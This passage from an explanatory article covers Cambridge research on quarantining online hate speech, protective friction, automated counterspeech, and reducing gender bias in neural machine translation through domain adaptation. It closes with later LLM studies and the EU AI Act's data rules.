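Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are right, so most users would soon learn to dismiss them. The classifier is still correct on almost 95% of all posts, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 99%.

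The same classifier's alerts are right more often for someone under attack. If 300 of the 1,000 messages sent to a politician are hateful, it flags 270 of them and 35 of the other 700, so about 89% of its alerts are right. The proposal is therefore much stronger as an optional tool for people who receive a lot of abuse than as a filter for everyone, which is another reason to prefer the Elective Method.

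The published figures do not show how often the Cambridge systems flagged innocent posts, so it is unclear how many of their alerts a user could trust. The paper reports that a 2017 system by other researchers identified 91% of offensive tweets but only 60% of hate speech, and it calls the second figure only slightly better than chance. That comparison is doubtful, since a program can find 60% of a rare category and still do far better than guessing if it flags little else. According to the University of Cambridge, Tomalin's laboratory had raised accuracy from 60% to 80% by December 2019.

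### The prototype and later developments

The researchers hoped to have a prototype in early 2020. Campus Reform's *UK academics set to launch 'virus' software for online ‘hate speech’*, an American news report, presented this as a launch in time for that year's presidential election. Nicholas Foong, a fourth-year engineering student whom Tomalin supervised, later built a more modest system, consisting of a classifier and an Android app that blurs offensive posts until the user chooses to read them. According to CRASSH's *Tackling the problem of online hate speech*, written during a Covid lockdown, the system took up 9MB, ran on a phone without an internet connection and, in Foong's words, could identify "up to 91% of offensive posts".

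The team built its prototype and showed that the classifier could be small enough for a phone. But the app ran on a simulated feed, so it cannot show whether people under attack would find the warnings useful or merely upsetting. The 91% figure is for offensive posts, and the 2017 system had already reached that level but had difficulty separating hate speech from other offensive language. The app also covers only part of the proposal, because it can hide a post from the phone's owner but not from other readers.

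CRASSH added that quarantining "obviates the need" for companies or governments to decide which messages are acceptable. That claim is too strong, because somebody still has to choose the training examples, write the labelling instructions and set the alert threshold, and on a commercial platform that would probably be the company.

Ullmann and Tomalin acknowledged other limits. Extremist recruiters often avoid hate speech and use triumphant or euphemistic language, which a quarantine would let through. The paper's methods also deal only with text, so they can miss hate speech that depends on an image. The paper's example is a misogynistic meme that Facebook left up in 2013, whose caption could pass for a joke about family planning without the photograph. CRASSH's article on the app also lists irony and satire as difficulties, and the researchers said in the press release that they expected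 an arms race between hate speech and the systems for limiting it.

Detection has since improved on some of these points. General-purpose AI models now process words and images together, so detection no longer has to rely on text alone. The Tyee's *Teaching Artificial Intelligence Zap Hate Speech* (2026) reports that Liam Hebert built a model at the University of Waterloo to interpret words by their group context, since a vicious insult in one group can be harmless in another. Publicly funded British research has also produced Nisien.ai, a company that works on detecting and responding to online hate, according to UKRI's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle online hate*.

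Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in January 2025 that its automated systems would focus on illegal and high-severity material, and that it would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. Much abusive speech is therefore subject to the procedure Ullmann and Tomalin criticised. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, by contrast, is closer to the Elective Method, because it requires the largest platforms to offer adults optional features that either reduce their exposure to abusive content or alert them to it.

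### The case for some friction

A quarantine deliberately delays users, whereas most software companies try to avoid delays. The 2019 paper argued that some delays are desirable, and Tomalin later devoted a separate article to the subject, *Rethinking online friction in the information society* (2023). He defines friction as an "unnecessary retardation" that delays a user in accomplishing a desired action. He dates visions of a frictionless future to at least 1995, when Bill Gates popularised the phrase "friction-free capitalism". Because this definition covers pop-up windows, adverts that link to the wrong page and late deliveries, he divides online friction into types before judging it.

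Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security Authentication as Protective Friction*, set out the main distinctions in his typology:

- Elective friction is optional, while users cannot avoid the non-elective kind.
- Users are aware of overt friction and unaware of covert friction.
- Friction may be intended or unintended.
- Impeding friction blocks an action until the user has dealt with it, and distracting friction only draws attention away.
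- Protective friction shields users from harm, as opposed to commercial friction.

In these terms, a Multipartite alert is non-elective, overt, intended, impeding and protective. The Elective Method differs only in being elective. Tomalin's example of protective friction is Microsoft's multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Removing every delay would remove this one along with the pop-ups, which helps to explain why he calls an entirely frictionless future "profoundly disturbing".

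That is a good argument against the slogan, though few engineers would defend it literally if reminded of passwords. Defining friction as unnecessary also causes a problem, because a login check that keeps out thieves then seems not to count as friction. Tomalin needs "unnecessary" to mean that the action could technically go ahead without the delay, but then the word no longer implies criticism.

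A harder question is whom the friction protects. Hate-speech alerts delay the sender to protect the recipient. Pan and colleagues, three of whom hold posts at the Shenzhen Public Credit Center, call the face scans and identity checks on government credit platforms "protective". These checks guard sensitive records against thieves, but they also require citizens to submit face scans and documents to a public authority. A typology that contrasts protective friction only with commercial friction has no obvious place for delays that serve a government.

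Pan and colleagues object that Tomalin's analysis is purely conceptual and offers no evidence of how users respond to protective friction. They plan to survey at least 400 users, and predict that identity checks will lower users' perceived risk but raise their perceived effort. Much of the other recent work is also still at the proposal stage. *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) proposes a field experiment that would combine friction with lessons on a platform's rules. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) argues that friction could reduce toxic content without censorship, and also proposes experiments.

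In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study that did observe users, researchers added friction, such as delays, to an AI tool that gives designers ideas. One participant fitted the delays into an existing way of working. Another, who had copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, rejected the friction outright, although it was meant to discourage that habit. Warnings to the senders of hate speech could fail in the same way, because a committed abuser will click "Yes", though they might make someone who is briefly angry think again.

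### Answering hate speech

The project's later work turned to counterspeech, the practice of replying to hateful or false messages to undermine them. The team held a workshop on the subject in September 2021, and Ullmann and Tomalin (2024) collected eight chapters by linguists, philosophers, lawyers, engineers and others in *Counterspeech*. Tomalin wrote the conclusion and, with James Roy and Shane Weisz, the chapter on automation. In a CRASSH piece also titled *Counterspeech*, Ullmann said that the team had studied tools such as the quarantine app, but that the most appealing strategies were always the ones "users can easily deploy themselves".

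Counterspeech and quarantining conflict to some extent. According to the open-access edition of Ullmann and Tomalin's volume, the greatest benefit of counterspeech is that it reaches bystanders and can stop them from becoming perpetrators. If a recipient deletes a post unread and it never appears, no bystander sees it and nobody needs to reply. But if it does appear, even behind a warning, someone has to read it before answering, and perhaps that should not be the person it attacks. A program that drafts replies could reduce that burden.

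In *Automating Counterspeech in Dialogue Systems*, a master's thesis that Tomalin proposed and supervised, Weisz (2022) adapted DialoGPT to reply to hate speech. DialoGPT is a conversational model with 345 million parameters, trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. Before further training, it tended to agree with hate speech, and one of its stock replies was "I don't know why you're being downvoted." Weisz trained it on 5,000 pairs of hateful messages and good replies, written under the supervision of operators from the charity StopHateUK, and also trained some versions on a larger crowd-sourced set.

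The new replies were closer to the experts' own than the baselines' were, scoring 6.3 percentage points higher for similarity of meaning and 1.5 points higher for shared wording. Thirty-six people rated replies from 1 to 5, and in general their ratings differed little between the best system and the charity's operators. However, the new replies were repetitive and occasionally inappropriate, and the model became worse at ordinary conversation.

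These ratings measure how good a reply looks to a sympathetic reader, not whether it changes anyone's behaviour. Weisz cites a 2021 study by Hangartner and colleagues in which replies that appealed to empathy reduced racist hate speech. The thesis includes no test of the automated replies on people who had posted hate speech, or on the bystanders whom the 2024 volume presents as an intended audience.

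## Gender bias in machine translation and when to correct it

In his 2016 opinion piece on translation and social justice, Tomalin cited the theorist Lawrence Venuti, who argues that fluent translations often entrench inequality by strengthening dominant cultures. His counterexample was English translations of Tamil writing by Dalits, which give literary standing to people at the bottom of the Indian caste system. He added that translating texts out of an endangered language can hasten its decline, while translating into it can strengthen it. The piece does not mention machine translation.

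Five years later he took up the subject with four colleagues from the digital democracies project and the Department of Engineering. *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation* (Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues, 2021) disputes a recommendation in the European Union's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that bias in a data set "needs to be addressed prior to training". The paper is about neural machine translation, in which a neural network learns from millions of paired sentences in two languages. Tomalin and his colleagues argue that, for such systems, data debiasing (altering the training data to remove a bias before training starts) is impractical and makes the translations worse. They recommend training the finished system further instead, a technique called domain adaptation.

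Tomalin wrote the first draft, Ullmann analysed the training data and Danielle Saunders built the systems. Ullmann and Saunders (2021) wrote an article for general readers in The Conversation about biased translation tools. Ullmann (2022) presented the data analysis and the experiments again in a book chapter.

### Men and women in the training data

The team's English-German corpus contained 17.2 million sentence pairs from sources including web pages and the Bible. In a random 5% of the corpus, Ullmann found 38,990 occurrences of "he" and 11,068 of "she" on the English side. "Girl" was almost three times as common as "boy", but it often appeared in sexualised phrases, with adjectives such as "naked" and "hot", that probably came from the web pages.

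German has separate masculine and feminine words for most professions, which makes the imbalance easy to count:

| Profession | Masculine form | Feminine form | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 853 (*Arzt*) | 35 (*Ärztin*) | 24 to 1 |
| Engineer | 451 | 6 | 75 to 1 |
| Teacher | 1,125 | 147 | 8 to 1 |
| Nurse | 7 | 64 | 1 to 9 |

The text of the paper puts *Arzt* at 38 times as common as *Ärztin*, which does not match the counts in its table. Both ratios are far from the ratio of men to women among German doctors, 45.5% of whom were women in 2014. But German speakers also use the masculine for a doctor of unspecified gender, so the counts do not compare male doctors with female ones. Tomalin and colleagues recognise this convention and regard it as a structural bias in its own right.

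Correcting the corpus by hand was not feasible because one person working nonstop, at five seconds a sentence, would need five and a half years.

### Balancing the data before training

The team therefore tested three automatic methods. A program found gendered sentences with a list of 104 English word pairs, such as "he" and "she". Suppose the corpus pairs "He is a doctor" with "Er ist ein Arzt":

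- Downsampling deletes the pair, because its English side mentions a man and no woman. "He thanked her" would stay.
- Upsampling keeps the pair and repeats others that mention more women than men, until the totals for the whole corpus are equal.
- Counterfactual augmentation creates "She is a doctor", translates it as "Sie ist Ärztin" and adds the new pair.

Human translators could not have handled so many new sentences, so the original system translated them, although it was itself biased.

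Saunders trained a new system from scratch on each altered corpus. The team measured general quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the word sequences in a translation match those in a human one. For gender they used WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure". Here "her" refers to the doctor, so a German translation should have *Ärztin*. WinoMT has these main measures:

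- Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the person has the right gender.
- ΔG is the F-score for men minus the F-score for women.
- ΔS is the accuracy for stereotypical cases, such as female nurses, minus the accuracy for cases that go against the stereotype, such as male nurses.

The team also reported the ratio of masculine to feminine translations. Ideally, ΔG and ΔS are close to 0 and the ratio is close to 1.

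| Training data | BLEU | Accuracy | Masculine to feminine | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1% | 3.4 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| Downsampled | 38.2 | 47.9% | 7.1 | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| Upsampled | 40.4 | 62.0% | 3.0 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Counterfactual | 41.1 | 59.1% | 3.4 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

Every method lowered translation quality, from 1.6 BLEU points with counterfactual data to 4.5 with downsampling. Only upsampling improved gender accuracy, by 3.2% in relative terms, but it lowered the BLEU score by 5.4%. The downsampled system's low ΔS is misleading, because a system that translated everybody as masculine would be right about half the time on both stereotypical and non-stereotypical cases, and so would have a ΔS near 0.

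Downsampling failed because it balanced only the English side. "Engineers say" has no gender in English, so it stays in the corpus, but its German translation, "Ingenieure sagen", is masculine. The method also removed some of the few feminine forms the system could have learned from.

The experiments show that three crude methods failed on one corpus, but they don't prove that every method would fail. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) give a more general reason for doubt in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a survey of the field, where they point out that bias is a matter of quality as well as quantity. A corpus with equal numbers of boys and girls could still describe the girls as "hot".

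### Correcting the finished system

Saunders and Byrne (2020) proposed the alternative in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*. They put 194 professions into the template "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", which gave 388 sentences, half with "his" and half with "her". They translated the sentences by machine and checked the results by hand. Further training the existing German system on this set took less than a minute.

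A network that trains on a narrow set of new sentences tends to get worse at everything else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and Byrne limited it with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

L is the error on the new sentences. θⱼ is the current value of one of the network's weights, and θⱼᴮ is its value in the original system. Fⱼ estimates how much the original system's performance depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose training moves two weights by 0.5 each. If F is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the penalties are 2.5λ and 0.025λ. Training therefore mostly changes weights that matter little for ordinary translation.

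| System | BLEU | Accuracy | Masculine to feminine | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1% | 3.4 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| Adapted | 40.8 | 78.3% | 1.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 |
| Adapted, no professions shared with WinoMT | 40.6 | 71.2% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| Adapted with the penalty | 42.2 | 74.2% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

With the penalty, the system gained 14.1 points of accuracy and lost only 0.5 BLEU points. Some of the gain could have come from learning profession words, since 86 of the 194 also appear in WinoMT. The team checked this by replacing those sentences with others such as "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy was still 11.1 points above the original, so vocabulary explains only part of the improvement.

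Saunders and Byrne had an even better method, which the 2021 paper leaves out. They kept the original system's fluent translation, built a lattice of versions that differed only in gender, such as *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin*, and used an adapted system to choose between them. Accuracy in German reached 81.7%, with a loss of 0.2 BLEU points. The method also works on other companies' translations. It raised Google Translate's accuracy in German from 59.4% to 80.0% without access to Google's system or data. Advice about training data wouldn't help someone without that access, so this is the best evidence for correcting bias afterwards.

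The 2021 comparison is less conclusive about timing than its subtitle, "why domain adaptation is better than data debiasing", suggests. It changes both the timing of the correction and the quality of the data, because the adaptation set had hand-checked translations and the counterfactual corpus did not. Saunders and Byrne's results help to separate the two. When they adapted a finished system to automatically generated counterfactual data, its accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 59.1% for the system that Saunders trained from scratch on such data and 78.3% for adaptation to the handmade set. The data sets differ in other ways, but data quality seems to matter more than timing. A further experiment could add the handmade sentences to the corpus before training.

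In a sense the team also followed the EU guideline, since they balanced their 388 sentences before training on them. They showed that engineers can balance a tiny data set instead of the whole corpus. This is sound practical advice for anyone who already has a working system.

WinoMT may overstate how well the method works, because it checks the gender of the doctor in the example above but not that of the nurse, which the sentence leaves open. A system that made every profession feminine whenever a sentence contained "her" could therefore get full marks, and the handmade sentences, which mention only one person each, would not discourage this.

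### Whether software should be less biased than its users

Tomalin and colleagues raise a philosophical objection to their own project. If a corpus accurately reflects a society in which most engineers are men, it is arguably not biased, and balancing it would introduce a bias. On this view, anyone who dislikes sexist language should try to persuade the people who use it to stop.

Their reply draws on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technologies influence behaviour whether or not anyone designed them to. If translation software will affect how people write anyway, its designers should make that influence as open and beneficial as possible. The authors compare such software to a speed camera, which cannot prevent speeding but encourages most drivers to slow down. They call their position a cautious "technological utopianism".

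They admit that critics could call it "quaintly naïve" to assume that less sexist software would make people less sexist. They ask what evidence supports this assumption but offer none, and claim only that such software has the potential to encourage change.

They did not need this argument for the sentences they tested, because *Arzt* is a mistranslation if the doctor is identified as a woman in the English, whatever the proportion of women in medicine. The ethical question arises when the original does not specify a gender. The Finnish pronoun *hän* means either "he" or "she", and in February 2020 Google Translate rendered two Finnish sentences as "She is a doctor" and "He is a nurse". These translations reverse the stereotypes but still add information that is not in the Finnish. WinoMT accuracy does not cover such cases, so the experiments cannot show whether adaptation would improve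 them. Offering both versions, as Google already did for some Turkish sentences, is better than any default.

Correcting gender bias can be justified even if it changes no one's behaviour. Savoldi and colleagues give the example of a woman who uses software to translate her own biography and must spend time correcting the masculine forms. The software serves her less well than it would serve a man, and this is reason enough to fix it.

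In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) studied how six large language models answer general questions in French. They looked for masculine generics, masculine forms that refer to mixed groups or to people of unknown gender. About 28% of answers showed this bias when the prompt contained no masculine generics, and about 79% when it did. To a large extent, the models copy the usage of the person writing to them. This complicates the comparison with a speed camera, because software that copies people's habits will reinforce them more than it corrects them. The study did not test whether the answers changed how anyone wrote.

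### Other languages, other genders and newer systems

Saunders and Byrne also adapted systems that translate from English into Spanish and Hebrew. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 67.8% in Spanish and from 51.3% to 65.2% in Hebrew, while BLEU fell by about half a point in each. But in Hebrew the gap between stereotypical and other cases fell only from 26.4 to 25.3. The method therefore extends beyond German, though not equally well on every measure, and the evidence covers only translation from English.

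It also covers only men and women. Tomalin and colleagues explain that many languages with grammatical gender have no widely accepted non-binary forms, and that WinoMT does not test for them. By then, Saunders and others had begun adapting systems with gender tags, including tags for neutral forms. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) presents this approach alongside other uses of adaptation. In *What about “em”?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) reported that commercial software still failed to handle newly coined pronouns.

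Large language models have since replaced the systems of 2019 as the state of the art in translation, but the bias remains. In September 2025 ChatGPT translated a male housekeeper into Italian as the feminine *la governante* and a female farmer as the masculine *il contadino*. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports this example and compares three related models on WinoMT. Llama 2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on data that included translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on translation instructions.

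| Model (Manna and colleagues) | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Masculine choices when the English has "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.3% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 22.6% | 78.4% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 52.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% |

Training on more translation data did not help, but training on instructions more than doubled accuracy for women. This supports Tomalin's view that a late stage of training can correct much of what a model has learned from biased data. The support is indirect, because the instructions were not meant to reduce gender bias and Manna and colleagues could not tell which part of them helped. Accuracy for men fell, and an older translation system, mBART, still had a slightly higher overall score than TowerInstruct. All three models are small and some years behind the best current ones.

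Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on sentences that WinoMT accuracy leaves out. Basque has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns, so a system that translates a Basque sentence about a doctor into Spanish or French usually has to choose a gender. The researchers found a systematic preference for masculine forms. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, found the same tendency in translations from English into Italian, as well as inconsistency within sentences. One translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" makes the same person feminine in the first half and masculine in the second.

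None of these studies adapted a current model to a small balanced dataset, so the 2021 paper's main recommendation remains untested on the systems people now use.

### What EU law now requires

Tomalin and colleagues blamed the 2019 guideline on a divide between the people who build AI systems in Python and those who discuss them in boardrooms using PowerPoint. The guideline was voluntary. The EU has since passed the AI Act, which is binding and has more moderate rules on training data.

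The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* applies only to high-risk systems. Their developers must examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, but need not be free of all bias.

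High-risk fields include employment, education and migration, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An ordinary translation app is unlikely to count as high-risk, though one inside a system that assesses asylum claims might. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for systems in these fields from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. They also let more developers use sensitive personal data to check for bias, under strict conditions, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this change does not require anyone to do so.

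A developer of a high-risk translation system could not ignore the original corpus and just adapt the model afterwards, because the article requires developers to examine the training data. But a developer who measured and recorded the imbalance, then adapted the system to a balanced set, could reasonably claim to have taken appropriate measures. Regulators have not yet tested that reading because the duties do not apply until the end of 2027.
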